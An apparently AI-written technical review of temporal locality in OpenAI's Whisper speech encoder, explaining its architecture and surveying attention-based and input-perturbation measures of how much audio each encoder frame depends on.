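# Temporal locality of representations and attention in the Whisper encoder

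## How Whisper turns audio into text, and four meanings of locality

Whisper is an OpenAI model that transcribes recorded speech. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). OpenAI published the models, and Whisper has since become a common component of other systems. Many language models that accept speech use its first half to process the sound (Cho, Choi and Kim, *Stride-k Subsampling*, 2026).

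That first half, the encoder, turns 30 seconds of audio into 1,500 vectors (lists of numbers), one for every 20 milliseconds. The second half, the decoder, writes text from those vectors one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Each vector can draw on the whole 30 seconds, so the design does not guarantee that vector 150 describes only the sound three seconds in. It might also hold information about a word at second 12 or a noise at second 25. Temporal locality is how closely each vector's contents are tied to its own moment in the audio. This matters in practice because anyone who wants to find the audio behind a wrong word has to know what the vectors behind that word contain.

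### From sound to 1,500 frames

The encoder takes exactly 30 seconds of audio. Whisper's standard code splits longer recordings into 30-second segments and pads shorter ones with zeros, which amount to digital silence. A four-second voice command therefore gets 26 seconds of padding, and the encoder processes all 30 seconds. In *Moonshine*, Jeffries, King and colleagues (2024) built a competing model largely to avoid processing this padding.

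Whisper takes audio in 30-second segments at 16,000 samples per second, so each segment is 480,000 numbers. The code first turns these into a log-Mel spectrogram, a grid of the sound's energy in each frequency band at each moment. For each 25 ms window (400 samples), it measures the energy in 80 bands, whose spacing roughly follows human hearing, and takes logarithms. The windows start 10 ms (160 samples) apart, so a segment gives 3,000 columns, called spectrogram frames.

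Whisper is not strictly local even before the neural network starts, because this step depends on the loudest point in the whole clip. According to Mintlify's *log mel spectrogram*, a page of documentation for OpenAI's code, the function finds that point in the spectrogram, sets a floor 80 decibels below it, and raises every lower value to the floor. A slammed door at second 25 can therefore erase very faint detail at second 3. For ordinary speech the effect is probably small, since 80 decibels is a wide range.

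Two convolutions of width 3 come next. Each computes every output from three neighbouring inputs, using the same learned weights at every position. The first keeps all 3,000 positions. The second moves two positions at a time, leaving 1,500, which are the encoder's frames. Successive frames are 160 × 2 = 320 samples apart, so at 16,000 samples per second there are 50 frames per second, or one every 20 ms.

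To find how much audio a single frame covers at this point, work backwards. The second convolution builds a frame from three neighbouring outputs of the first. Each of those comes from three spectrogram frames, and because they overlap, the three together draw on five. Five windows of 25 ms, each starting 10 ms after the one before, span

25 + 4 × 10 = 65 ms.

Each frame starts 20 ms after the previous one, so neighbouring frames share 45 ms of audio. Frames three apart share 5 ms, and frames four apart share none. Cho and colleagues calculated these overlaps to find how many frames they could drop without leaving gaps in the audio. They compare Whisper with wav2vec 2.0, another speech model, which initially computes each frame from 25 ms of audio at the same 20 ms spacing, so its neighbouring frames share only 5 ms.

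The 65 ms is an upper limit, because the spectrogram code fades each 25 ms window towards zero at both ends, so sound near the edges contributes little. The overlap still matters when interpreting later evidence, because neighbouring Whisper frames would resemble each other even if no information moved between them.

Finally, the encoder adds a position embedding to each frame. This is a fixed vector, built from sine waves of different frequencies and unique to each of the 1,500 positions. Without it, later layers could not distinguish frame 150 from frame 900 by position, because self-attention alone treats the frames as an unordered collection.

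Converting a time to a frame number means multiplying seconds by 50. Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, write the rule for Whisper as

f = ⌈(t / 30) × 1500⌉,

where t is the time in seconds and the brackets mean rounding up. The divisor stays 30 even for a four-second clip, because the padding always brings the input to full length. A word that runs from 3.0 to 3.5 seconds corresponds to frames 150 to 175. In the 1,000 French recordings that Mohebbi and colleagues selected from Common Voice, a crowd-sourced speech corpus, the average word lasts 369 ms, or about 19 frames. So the 65 ms that a frame starts out with is less than a fifth of a typical word there. If Whisper recognises whole words in its encoder, the layers must gather the rest from other frames.

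### The encoder layers

The frames now pass through a stack of layers that have the same design but different learned weights. The released models differ mainly in the number of layers and the length of each frame's vector (the width).

| Model | Encoder layers | Decoder layers | Width | Heads per layer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 4 | 4 | 384 | 6 | 39M |
| base | 6 | 6 | 512 | 8 | 74M |
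| small | 12 | 12 | 768 | 12 | 244M |
| medium | 24 | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 769M |
| large | 32 | 32 | 1,280 | 20 | 1,550M |
| turbo | 32 | 4 | 1,280 | 20 | 809M |

The first five rows follow Radford and colleagues. OpenAI added turbo later, and its parameter count comes from OpenAI's project page on GitHub. The model card, Hugging Face's *Whisper large-v3-turbo*, describes turbo as a version of large with the decoder cut from 32 layers to 4, so experiments on turbo's encoder still use a full-depth encoder. The models tiny.en and base.en are English-only versions with the same shapes as tiny and base.

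Inside a layer, information moves between frames in one place only, the self-attention step. For every frame the layer computes three shorter vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. How well the query of frame i matches the key of frame j determines the attention weight

α(i, j) = softmax over j of ( q(i) · k(j) / √d ),

where d is the length of the query vector. The softmax makes all the weights positive and makes the weights of frame i sum to 1. Frame i then receives the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. If α(150, 155) is 0.4, frame 155 supplies 40% of the weight in what frame 150 takes in.

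Each layer runs this operation several times in parallel, with separate learned parameters, and each copy is called an attention head. Tiny's encoder has four layers with six heads each, for a total of 24. In the same layer, one head can put almost all its attention weight on neighbouring frames while another spreads it over the whole clip, so averaging over heads can hide a head that carries long-distance information.

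After self-attention, a small feed-forward network transforms each frame separately. The layer adds both results to the frame's existing vector (x becomes x plus the attention output, then x plus the feed-forward output), as a copy of OpenAI's code on Hugging Face shows. Each frame thus has one vector, called the residual stream, that every layer adds to. The 65 ms of audio that a frame began with therefore have a direct route to the last layer, whatever the attention heads add from other frames.

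Each attention head can attend from any frame to any other. Mohebbi and colleagues note that Whisper's encoder does not support a mask to exclude padding, so frames of speech and frames of padded silence can put weight on each other. Each head computes 1,500 × 1,500 weights (2.25 million), whether the clip lasts two seconds or the full 30.

### The decoder and the word error rate

The decoder starts from a few control tokens that set the language, the task (transcription or translation) and whether to write timestamps, which are rounded to the nearest 20 ms. It then predicts the transcript token by token. Each decoder layer attends first to the tokens so far and then, through cross-attention, to the audio. In cross-attention, the queries come from the text positions, and the keys and values come from the 1,500 frames output by the encoder's last layer. At each step, the decoder outputs a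 probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the decoding procedure chooses among them.

A word in the transcript can therefore depend on both the audio and the text before it. Radford and colleagues encouraged this by supplying the transcript of the preceding segment in part of the training, hoping the model would learn to use longer stretches of text to resolve unclear audio. Even if the encoder turns out to be highly local, earlier text can still influence the transcript through the decoder.

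The usual score for a transcript is the word error rate, or WER:

WER = (substituted + deleted + inserted words) / words in the reference transcript.

If the reference is "the cat sat on the mat" and a model writes "the cat sat on mat today", it has dropped one word and added one, so its WER is 2/6, about 33%. WER can exceed 100% because there is no limit on the number of inserted words. Jeffries and colleagues saw this with their own model on very short recordings where the speaker says only "Yes." or "Okay." and the output repeats itself.

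WER also counts differences that no listener would mind as errors, such as how a contraction is split. Radford and colleagues standardise both texts before scoring, which lowered Whisper's WER by up to half on several datasets, so figures from papers that standardise text differently are not directly comparable. WER also doesn't show when in the audio the errors occurred.

### Four claims in one word

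People who call Whisper local may be making any of four claims. *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* (EllenaR, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong about the tiny model, makes or suggests all four. The claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

Local attention means that the attention weight α(i, j) is large only when frames i and j are close together. Anyone with the model can check this directly in each head. EllenaR found the encoder's attention "highly localized" and contrasted it with language models, where attention often follows meaning rather than distance.

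Local dependence means that a frame's final-layer vector depends almost entirely on the audio around that frame. For example, the vector for frame 150 would stay almost the same if we replaced all the audio except a short stretch around second 3. The length of the stretch that affects the vector is the frame's effective context. Finding it requires a test that changes the input or a calculation that approximates such a test. This sense of locality matters most for attributing an error to a moment of audio.

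Locality can also mean that features are brief. A feature is a neuron, or a direction in the vectors, that responds to one kind of input. Many of those EllenaR examined respond to single speech sounds such as "m" or "sh", and such a feature may be active for only a few frames. But how long a feature stays active is separate from how much audio it depends on. A feature that marks the presence of speech could stay on for ten seconds even if its value at each frame depends only on that frame's own 65 ms of audio. A feature could also be active for just 40 ms, on the last sound of a word, and still depend on the whole word.

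Local reading means that the decoder uses only a short run of frames while it writes a given word. EllenaR's evidence for this was that overwriting a short run of encoder outputs removed particular words from the transcript. Even if the decoder reads locally for every word, the frames it reads may contain information from elsewhere in the audio. For example, it could read only frames 150 to 175 and still pick up information that the encoder had moved there from second 12.

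The difference between local attention and local dependence is the easiest to overlook. Suppose no head in any layer attends more than ten frames away. In the first layer, frame 110 puts half its attention weight on frame 120, and in the second, frame 100 puts half its weight on frame 110. Frame 100 never attends directly to frame 120, but it still receives information from it through frame 110. Changing the audio at 2.4 seconds can therefore change the vector at 2.0 seconds.

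Lookahead that accumulates across layers is a practical problem in live speech recognition. Jia, Tamm and Van hamme (2026), in *Selective Lookahead for Attention-Based Streaming ASR*, consider an encoder that splits audio into chunks and lets each chunk attend to one chunk ahead. After ℓ layers, a chunk depends on audio ℓ chunks ahead. With their 12 layers and 768 ms chunks, the lookahead would grow from under a second to more than nine seconds. They prevent this by barring the future chunk from attending to later chunks, a restriction that Whisper does not have.

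Choi, Someki and colleagues (2025), in *On-device Streaming Discrete Speech Units*, give the general formula. If each frame may attend to l frames on its left and r on its right, then after n layers it can draw on

(l + r) × n + c frames,

with c = 1 for the frame itself. Put ten frames on each side, a window of 200 ms either way. In tiny's four layers that reaches 81 frames, or 0.8 seconds in each direction, about two of those French words. In large's 32 layers it reaches 641 frames, 6.4 seconds each way. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) derives the same growth for language models that attend only backwards: L layers with a window of W positions, the current one included, reach back L × (W − 1).

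These numbers are upper limits. *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022), also about language models, distinguishes how far information could travel from how far away a model uses it, because passing information along over several hops is harder to learn than fetching it in one. So in a deep encoder with a narrow attention pattern, a frame may depend on half a word or on several seconds of audio, and we can't tell which from the attention map alone.

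Attention maps can also mislead in the opposite direction, by overstating the influence of distant frames. A frame receives each value vector multiplied by its attention weight, so a high weight on a small vector contributes little. Mohebbi and colleagues cite work on text models in which high weights fell on tokens with small value vectors. A head in Whisper could likewise put most of its weight on frames ten seconds away and barely change the attending frame.

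## Ways to measure how much audio a frame depends on

An attention map can understate or overstate the influence of distant audio, so researchers have tried correcting the map for one layer, combining the maps of all the layers, or changing the input instead of analysing attention. The simplest measure, diagonality, only summarises the map as it is.

### Diagonality

Zhang, Loweimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Usefulness of Self-Attention for Automatic Speech Recognition with Transformers*, wanted a single number for how closely a head's attention stays near each frame. They first define the centrality of frame i:

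C(i) = 1 − ( Σ over j of α(i, j) · |i − j| ) / ( largest |i − j| in the clip ).

The sum is the average distance, in frames, from frame i to the frames it attends to, weighted by attention. The denominator is the distance to the farthest frame. Diagonality is the average of C(i) over all frames. It equals 1 if every frame attends only to itself, which puts all the weight on the diagonal of the map, and 0 if every frame attends only to the frame farthest away.

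Take frame 750, in the middle of Whisper's 1,500. The farthest frame is 750 away. If a head spreads its attention evenly over frame 750 and the ten frames on each side, the average distance is

2 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) / 21 = 110 / 21 ≈ 5.2 frames,

and C = 1 − 5.2/750 ≈ 0.993. If the head spreads its attention evenly over all 1,500 frames, the average distance is 375 and C = 0.5. Other patterns give these scores:

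| Where frame 750 puts its attention | Average distance (frames) | Centrality |
|---|---|---|
| All on itself | 0 | 1.000 |
| Evenly over ±10 frames (0.2 s each way) | 5.2 | 0.993 |
| Half on itself, half on a frame 2 s away | 50 | 0.933 |
| Half on itself, half on a frame 6 s away | 150 | 0.800 |
| Evenly over ±300 frames (6 s each way) | 150 | 0.800 |
| Evenly over all 1,500 frames | 375 | 0.500 |

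The score depends only on the average distance, so very different attention patterns can get the same score. A head that takes half its input from a sound two seconds away, several words earlier or later, still scores 0.93. If that sound is six seconds away, the head scores 0.80, the same as a head that spreads its attention over twelve seconds of audio.

Whisper's fixed input length makes high scores even easier to get. Suppose a clip has four seconds of speech, in frames 1 to 200, followed by padding. If frame 100 attends evenly to all the speech, the average distance is 50 frames. The farthest frame is in the padding, 1,400 frames away, so C = 1 − 50/1,400 ≈ 0.96. This score suggests strong locality, even though the head attends to the whole utterance with no preference for nearby sound. Attention spread evenly over all 1,500 frames also scores well above zero, with a diagonality of about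 0.56 when averaged over all rows.

Zhang and colleagues measured diagonality in a recogniser with 12 encoder layers, trained on 81 hours of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*. The average rose from 0.575 in the first layer, about the same as for a layer with no preference for nearby frames, to 0.925 in the last. To check whether the upper layers needed their attention, the researchers trained new models with plain feed-forward layers at the top, which cannot move information between frames. With two such layers, the character error rates on two test sets were 3.6% and 4.6%, against 3.5% and 4.6% for the original design. With six, they rose to 4.2% and 5.3%.

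High diagonality pointed to layers that could do without attention. It didn't show that the final vectors were local, since the lower layers had already mixed information over long distances. Diagonality measures how local the attention is within one layer, so it is weak evidence of how much audio a frame depends on.

Diagonality can also mislead in comparisons between designs. *Branchformer* (Peng, Dalmia and colleagues, 2022) reports lower diagonality in its encoder than in a standard Transformer. But each Branchformer layer has a second, convolution-based branch that handles nearby frames, so the attention can focus on distant ones without making the encoder as a whole any less local.

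Entropy can separate some attention patterns that have the same diagonality score. *Understanding Self-Attention of Self-Supervised Audio Transformers* (Yang, Liu and Lee, 2020) also computes the average entropy of each row of the map, −Σ α(i, j) log α(i, j), which is high when attention is spread thinly. In the table above, the two patterns with a diagonality of 0.80 have entropies of about 0.7 and 6.4. The paper adds a third score for "vertical" heads, in which every frame attends to the same few places. In the models it studied, which learn from unlabelled speech by filling in masked stretches, switching off the 24 most diagonal heads sharply reduced phone classification accuracy (a phone is a single speech sound). Switching off heads with spread-out attention improved it. Vertical heads mattered more for recognising the speaker.

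For the question of how much audio a frame depends on, the share of weight inside a window is easier to interpret than an average distance. Alastruey, Ferrando and colleagues (2022), in *On the Locality of Attention in Direct Speech Translation*, define

D(w) = average over i of Σ C(i, j), for all j within w/2 frames of i,

where C(i, j) is now the contribution of frame j to frame i, as a share of the total. If we use attention weights as the contributions, a head with half its weight six seconds away gets D = 0.5 for a window of ±10 frames, which is exactly what we would want to know. Plotting D for many window sizes shows where the rest of the weight lies.

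### Weighing what the attention carries

Alastruey and colleagues did not use raw attention weights as contributions, because a weight says nothing about the size of the vector it multiplies. The attention norm takes that size into account. Mohebbi and colleagues adapted it from text models to speech. For a single pair of frames it is

N(i, j) = (1/H) Σ over heads h of ‖ α_h(i, j) · v_h(j) · W_h ‖,

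where H is the number of heads, v_h(j) is frame j's value vector in head h, W_h is the matrix that converts the head's output to the width of the residual stream, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. Suppose frame 150 gives frame 600 a weight of 0.5, and frame 600's converted value vector has length 0.2. It gives frame 155 a weight of only 0.1, but the vector there has length 3. Their norms are 0.1 and 0.3, so the nearby frame contributes three times as much with a fifth of the weight.

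The formula has two gaps. It takes the length separately in each head, so two heads that add opposite vectors count as two contributions even though they cancel out. And it leaves out the vector that frame i already had, which passes straight through in the residual stream. Alastruey and colleagues close both gaps by adding up the heads before taking the length, and by adding frame i's existing vector x(i) to its own contribution:

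C(i, j) = ‖ Σ over h of α_h(i, j) · v_h(j) · W_h ‖ for j ≠ i,

C(i, i) = ‖ Σ over h of α_h(i, i) · v_h(i) · W_h + x(i) ‖.

Researchers found that in the 12-layer encoder of their speech translation model, each position's contribution to itself made up about 65% of the total in each layer. They left these self-contributions out of their heat maps because the other contributions were not visible otherwise. Self-contributions this large make almost any layer look local, and the researchers warn that a score based on the total can be too sensitive to them.

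They chose a window for each layer by moving outwards from the diagonal until the average contribution stayed below a small threshold. For translation from English to German, the windows in the upper nine layers ranged from 5 to 21 positions, and 13–23% of the total contribution fell outside them. They then trained a model that could attend only within those windows in the upper nine layers. It translated about as well as the original, with a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations) of 22.49 against 22.53. A fifth of the contribution to a layer can therefore come from frames that a model doesn't need. However, this model was trained without those frames, and the original might have done worse if they had been cut off without retraining.

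Value zeroing makes an actual change to the layer. Mohebbi and colleagues set the value vectors of a group of frames J to zero, keep the attention weights as they were, recompute the layer's output for frame i, and measure how far it has turned from the original:

Z(i, J) = 1 − cos( x̃(i), x̃(i) with J zeroed ),

where x̃(i) is the output vector and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way. Because the comparison uses the layer's full output, it takes account of the residual stream and the feed-forward network. If frame i's own vector outweighs everything it receives, the score stays low.

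Mohebbi and colleagues tested which measure to trust on French sentences in which they knew where the relevant information was. *Livre* (book) and *livres* (books) sound the same, so a recogniser has to get the spelling from another word, such as the article *les*. The recogniser XLSR-53 has no decoder, so this has to happen in its encoder. Value zeroing and attention norms both showed the article contributing strongly to the noun in the encoder's middle layers, notably 10, 12 and 15. Separately, a simple classifier given only the noun's vectors became much more accurate at distinguishing singular from plural around layer 10. Raw attention weights were close to uniform and showed little of the article's contribution. These results are good evidence for value zeroing and attention norms, although they come from one kind of grammatical dependence.

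Both measures still cover only one layer. By layer 10, the vector at frame 150 may already contain information from frame 400, and zeroing frame 150 removes that as well. The score therefore shows which positions exchanged information in layer 10, but not which audio the information came from. Zeroing single frames can also understate their importance in Whisper, because neighbouring frames cover overlapping audio and may supply nearly the same information. Mohebbi and colleagues largely avoid this problem by zeroing all the frames of a word together.

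### Multiplying attention maps across layers

Attention rollout traces information back to the encoder's input by multiplying the attention maps of all the layers. In the earlier example, frame 120 reached frame 100 through frame 110, with a weight of one half in each layer. The product of the two maps links frame 100 to frame 120 with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, although neither map links them directly.

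Plain rollout inherits the faults of raw attention weights. It also gives the same map whichever output we want to explain, as *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) points out for models that answer questions about images. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) introduced a version that weights attention by its effect on a chosen output. *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023) gives a simpler formula, which for rows that stand for the receiving frames becomes

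A′ = I + average over heads of (A ∘ G),

R = A′(L) · … · A′(2) · A′(1).

Here A is a head's attention map, and G is the gradient of the chosen output y with respect to A, so each entry of G measures how much y would rise if that attention weight rose slightly. The symbol ∘ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, I is the identity matrix, which represents the residual stream, and L is the number of layers. A link between two frames gets a high score if its weight is large and increasing that weight would raise y. Increasing the weight on a tiny value vector would hardly change y, so the gradient also corrects for small value vectors.

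The method needs a single number y. For a classifier, y can be the score of a class. *Interpreting Pretrained Speech Models for Automatic Speech Assessment of Voice Disorders* (2024) used such a score to map which parts of a spectrogram mattered to it. A Whisper frame is a vector of 384 to 1,280 numbers. We could choose one feature's value as y, but the map would apply only to that feature. We could also choose the probability of an output token, but the saliency map would then mix the encoder's behaviour with the decoder's.

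The 2020 method also keeps only positive values, so a distant frame that lowers y disappears from the map. The identity matrix I gives the residual stream the same fixed weight in every layer, regardless of how much of the frame's vector came through it.

### Changing the input

*Effective Context in Neural Speech Models* (Meng, Goldwater and Tang, 2025) proposes two ways to measure effective context, neither of which requires any information about attention.

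The first is truncation. Let x(1), …, x(T) be the input frames and f(…)_t the vector that the model computes for frame t. Keep only the W frames on each side of t, run the model again, and compare:

d( f(x(1), …, x(T))_t , f(x(t − W), …, x(t + W))_t ).

The distance d can be the Euclidean distance between the two vectors, or the change in the error rate of a classifier that uses them. Averaging d over many frames and recordings for increasingly large windows shows how much audio the model needs before the result stops changing.

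Truncation changes the input itself, so its effect is easy to interpret, but it removes everything outside the window at once. It therefore can't distinguish important audio just beyond the edge from important audio ten seconds away. The window is also symmetric, which could hide a difference between past and future. An abrupt cut is itself unusual input, so part of the change may come from the cut rather than the missing speech. Whisper's encoder always takes 30 seconds of audio, so the experimenter also has to choose what fills the gap and keep the remaining audio in place to preserve its position embeddings.

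Their second method uses the Jacobian, the table of derivatives that gives how much each number in a frame's vector changes for a tiny change in each number of the input. The influence of input frame τ on the vector h(t) is

s(t, τ) = √( Σ over d, k of ( ∂h_d(t) / ∂x_k(τ) )² ),

where d runs over the numbers in the vector and k over the numbers in the input frame. Adding up the influences of all pairs of frames that are σ frames apart gives the relative influence

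S(σ) = Σ s(t, t + σ),

which Meng and colleagues scale so that it sums to 1 over the offsets they measure. A plot of S shows how influence falls off with distance, separately for past and future. To compare layers they use one number, 1 − S(0), which they call contextualization: the share of influence that comes from frames other than the frame itself.

Contextualization is a convenient number, but it leaves out distance. If S(0) is 0.4, contextualization is 0.6 whether the rest of the influence comes from within 40 ms or from five seconds away on either side, so we need the whole curve to measure locality.

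A Jacobian also describes only the effect of tiny changes to the audio. A frame's vector may hardly respond to small changes in a clearly spoken word nearby, but still change a lot if we delete the word. We would detect that dependence by truncating the audio, but could miss it with the Jacobian, so it makes sense to use both.

The other drawback is the amount of computation, since the calculation takes one backward pass through the model for each number in the vector. For Whisper large, that means 1,280 passes per frame, or 1.92 million for all the frames in a single clip, so in practice one would have to sample frames.

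### What HuBERT and supervised models use

Meng and colleagues first applied truncation to HuBERT, a 12-layer model that learns from unlabelled speech by predicting masked stretches. For each layer, they trained a linear classifier to identify phones from the vectors, then cut the input to windows of different sizes. The recordings came from the *Wall Street Journal* corpus and averaged 7.8 seconds. Very narrow windows greatly increased the phone error rate, but with a window of about 2 seconds it was close to its full-recording value in every layer. The vectors themselves needed a window of about 4 seconds to settle. The researchers conclude that HuBERT's effective context is about 2 seconds on either side of a frame.

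Audio between one and two seconds away from a frame still changed HuBERT's vectors, but not in a way that affected which phone the classifier chose. This matters for Whisper because how local a frame is can depend on what it is used for, and a stable error rate doesn't prove that the rest of the vector is stable.

The Jacobian was also computed for three 6-layer Transformers of the same design, one trained to track the pitch of the voice, one to identify the phone at each frame and one to identify the word. In all three, influence fell off quickly and about equally in both directions, and most of it came from the frame itself. But the pitch model used the least context, the phone model more, and the word model the most, with a lower central peak and more influence from far away. Since the design was the same, the difference must come from what the models learned to do.

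HuBERT and two similar models, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, were less contextualized than the phone model and much less than the word model. Their contextualization rose from layer 1 to about layer 7 and then levelled off. More contextualized layers generally gave lower error rates for phones and words, except for the last two layers of wav2vec 2.0. But the supervised models used more context than the 12-layer models and still made slightly more errors on phones and words.

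If HuBERT needs so little context, it should work on live speech without retraining. The researchers ran it as a sliding window and classified phones from layer 9. With all the past audio and only 400 ms of lookahead, the phone error rate was 12.5%, against 11.9% with the full recording. Also limiting the past audio to 2 seconds raised the error rate to 13.7%. Most of what the classifier needs is therefore within this window, though earlier audio helps a little.

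These numbers may not hold for Whisper, because effective context depended on the training task. Whisper learned to transcribe whole sentences, which seems closer to identifying words than to filling in masked sound. On the other hand, Whisper has a decoder that can combine information from different frames, so its encoder may not need to. Meng and colleagues leave Whisper to future work, and no later paper appears to have applied either of their measures to it.

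Cho and colleagues used a less direct measure on Whisper. They compared frames one to five steps apart using CKA, a score for how similarly two sets of vectors are arranged. Before the encoder layers, similarity declined gradually with distance, as expected for frames whose audio overlaps. After the last layer of Whisper large, it fell by 14.0% at the first step and 11.3% at the second, then by 5.1%, 1.5% and 0.5% at the next three. They take the levelling-off as a sign that the encoder spreads information over a wider neighbourhood. That is plausible, but similarity alone doesn't show that one frame depends on another's audio, because frames can also resemble each other when the speaker's voice or the background noise stays the same.

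*Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Enhance and Explain Brain Encoding Performance* (2025) used Whisper's layers to predict recorded brain activity. The part of that prediction that could also be made from the last 50 ms of sound shrank steadily through the layers, while later layers reflected longer stretches of sound. Results for a 500 ms window varied between brain regions. These findings are consistent with frames gathering context as they pass through the encoder, but they don't show how far away that context is.

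### What a model can use and what it does use

*Beyond the Utterance* (Flynn and Ragni, 2026) shows that speech recognition can benefit from audio much further away than HuBERT's short effective context. Flynn and Ragni trained encoders that output text without a separate decoder on 58,000 hours of podcasts, with a separate model for each of ten input lengths from 10 seconds to an hour. On Earnings-22, a set of recorded company earnings calls, 21.8 minutes of context reduced WER by 11.5% compared with 10 seconds, from about 27.5% to 24.3%. Most of this gain was already present at 5.5 minutes, and context beyond 21.8 minutes gave no further improvement.

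Cutting a recording into segments leaves words near each cut with context on only one side. Longer segments mean fewer cuts, so they can reduce WER even if the distant audio itself doesn't help. With the input length fixed at 20 seconds, overlapping the segments reduced WER on Earnings-22 from 27.6% to 26.2%. Flynn and Ragni avoid this problem by sliding a window along the whole recording, so that each frame has context on both sides.

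The benefit also depended heavily on the material, and was largest for recordings unlike the training data. On podcasts similar to those in training, there was little to gain beyond 20–80 seconds. Yet their attention maps showed that the models attended across the full length they had trained on, whichever dataset they were transcribing. Attention that spans minutes of audio is therefore not proof that the audio improves the transcript.

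One experiment tested what the models took from distant audio by keeping the real context near a 20-second target and replacing the rest of the hour with other material. Pieces from elsewhere in the same recording did less harm than pieces from other recordings. When the test was repeated with a single synthetic voice, text from the same recording still did the least harm, so the models were using its words or topic. Making the synthetic voice more like the original speakers helped regardless of the words, so the models were also adapting to the voice. Distant audio could also do harm, since joining unrelated TED talks to a recording raised the error rate, and training on joined recordings did not fix this.

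Context can refer to three different quantities. Available context is determined by a model's design, and for Whisper it is the full 30 seconds. Effective context is the audio that changes a particular trained model's vectors or output. Useful context is the audio that improves the transcript, and the results on TED talks show that a model can use context that makes its output worse. Flynn and Ragni report minutes of context and Meng and colleagues report seconds, but these results don't conflict, because the models were trained differently and tested for different things.

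Useful context has no single length. *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate* (2026) restricted a recogniser's encoder to the audio inside fixed windows. With windows of about 4.8 seconds or longer, its accuracy came much closer to that of the same design with full context. Adding a separate language model, which knows which word sequences are likely, reduced WER by 22.2% with full context and by 55.8% when the encoder had much less audio. Knowledge of text can make up for some missing audio, though not all of it when the windows are very short. Whisper's decoder could compensate in a similar way.

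Flynn and Ragni also ran one small test that included Whisper. They made 20 recordings, each about 20 seconds long, in which a speaker says a sentence with some words distorted or mispronounced, a second speaker asks for a repeat, and the first speaker says it again clearly. They then measured how often recognisers transcribed a target word correctly in the first version of the sentence. No model exceeded 35% accuracy without the repeat. When the repeat was included, the largest Whisper models reached 85% (17 of 20), while no model outside the Whisper family exceeded 45%.

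Twenty recordings is very few, but the difference is large, and it shows that a word in Whisper's transcript can depend on audio that comes seconds later. Averages over clean speech can miss this dependence. When a word is clear, Whisper may not need distant audio, and a Jacobian averaged over thousands of such words would show a short effective context. The long-range dependence might appear only when the local sound is poor, which is also when transcription errors are most likely. The test doesn't determine whether the encoder carries information from the repeat back to the distorted word's frames or the decoder reads the later frames directly.

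## Where the encoder's attention goes, and what happens when its window is narrowed

If the encoder carries information from a clear repeat back to a distorted word, either some attention heads must reach across several seconds or many must pass the information along in short steps. EllenaR mapped attention in Whisper tiny and found that most heads stay close to their own frame, but one or two in each layer reach much further. EllenaR then narrowed the attention window until the transcript broke down.

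### The attention map of Whisper tiny

EllenaR combined the attention maps of tiny's four encoder layers using the gradient-weighted form of attention rollout. While someone is speaking, nearly all the weight lies close to the diagonal, so each frame draws on its neighbours. The speech in the plotted clip ends at about frame 500, ten seconds in, and every later frame attends back to that point. A frame at second 25, for example, draws on audio from 15 seconds earlier.

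Tiny's attention is local during speech but very far from local in the padding, which makes up two-thirds of this clip. No one seems to have tested why. The padding frames might record that the speech has ended, which would help the decoder stop producing text at the right point. The pattern could also be a by-product of the requirement that each frame's attention weights sum to 1, since a head must assign that weight somewhere even when the surrounding silence contains nothing useful. The gradient weighting is slight evidence against this second explanation, because it plays down links that have little effect on the output.

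The bright diagonal is weaker evidence of locality than it looks. Rollout adds the identity matrix in every layer, so the map would have a bright diagonal even if every head attended evenly to the whole clip. Locality depends on how little weight falls away from the diagonal, which is hard to see after averaging over heads. Suppose four of a layer's six heads spread their weight evenly over 21 nearby frames, and the other two spread theirs over all 1,500. In the average, each nearby frame gets a weight of about 0.032 and each distant frame about 0.0002. The diagonal band is more than 140 times brighter than the rest, although a third of the attention is spread across the whole clip.

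Tiny may be similar to this example. Replying to Neel Nanda in the comments on the post, EllenaR said that about four of the six heads in each layer are highly local and can be restricted to ten frames on either side without harm. One or two heads per layer are less local, and EllenaR attributed the damage from narrowing every head's window to them. Across the encoder's four layers, that makes about 16 local heads and four to eight that attend further away.

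EllenaR judged this by looking at the heads' patterns, and did not publish their attention distances or the transcripts from masking only the local heads. But the conclusion fits the rest of the evidence. As Nanda pointed out, narrowing the window could hurt the transcript only if some heads were using information from outside it. EllenaR also wrote that the few long-range heads do all the mixing between positions. That overstates their role, because a head limited to ten frames can still move information by 0.2 seconds, about half the length of a word, in each layer.

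### Mixing between words in larger models

Mohebbi and colleagues also ran their test on the encoders of Whisper base, small and medium, using French words such as *livre* and *livres*. For each encoder layer, they calculated what share of the mixing into the ambiguous word came from the word that determines its spelling. They then compared the trained model with a copy with random weights.

In medium's 24 encoder layers, this share was about the same with trained weights as with random weights, except for a slight rise in layers 19–21 and 23–24. The accuracy of the classifier for singular versus plural improved gradually through the layers, with a jump at layer 20. Together, these results suggest that medium moves only a little grammatical information between words, and does so late in the encoder. Base and small showed the same general pattern of low scores.

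This does not necessarily conflict with the long-range heads that EllenaR found in every layer of tiny, because the two studies measured different things. Mohebbi and colleagues' score is a share, so it stays low if a word draws heavily on the whole sentence without favouring the article. Tiny's long-range heads could also carry information other than grammar, such as the speaker's voice, the background noise or where the speech ends.

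The French test also provides little evidence about distances of several seconds, because in 720 of the 1,000 recordings the deciding word is a determiner, which usually comes just before its noun. There is little need for the encoder to resolve the ambiguity, because the decoder has already written *les* by the time it writes *livres* and can get the plural from that. A fairer test of the encoder would require information that the decoder can't get from the transcript so far, such as a clue that comes after the ambiguous word.

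### How heads find their neighbours

An attention head could find nearby frames by using the position embeddings, which are similar for neighbouring positions, or by matching similar sounds, since neighbouring frames overlap by 45 ms. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) present some evidence in *Speaking Clearly* that position matters more. They were building a speech codec, which compresses and reconstructs speech, on top of a frozen Whisper encoder. They removed the position embeddings and compared attention maps from a middle layer for a recording of someone counting from one to four and back again.

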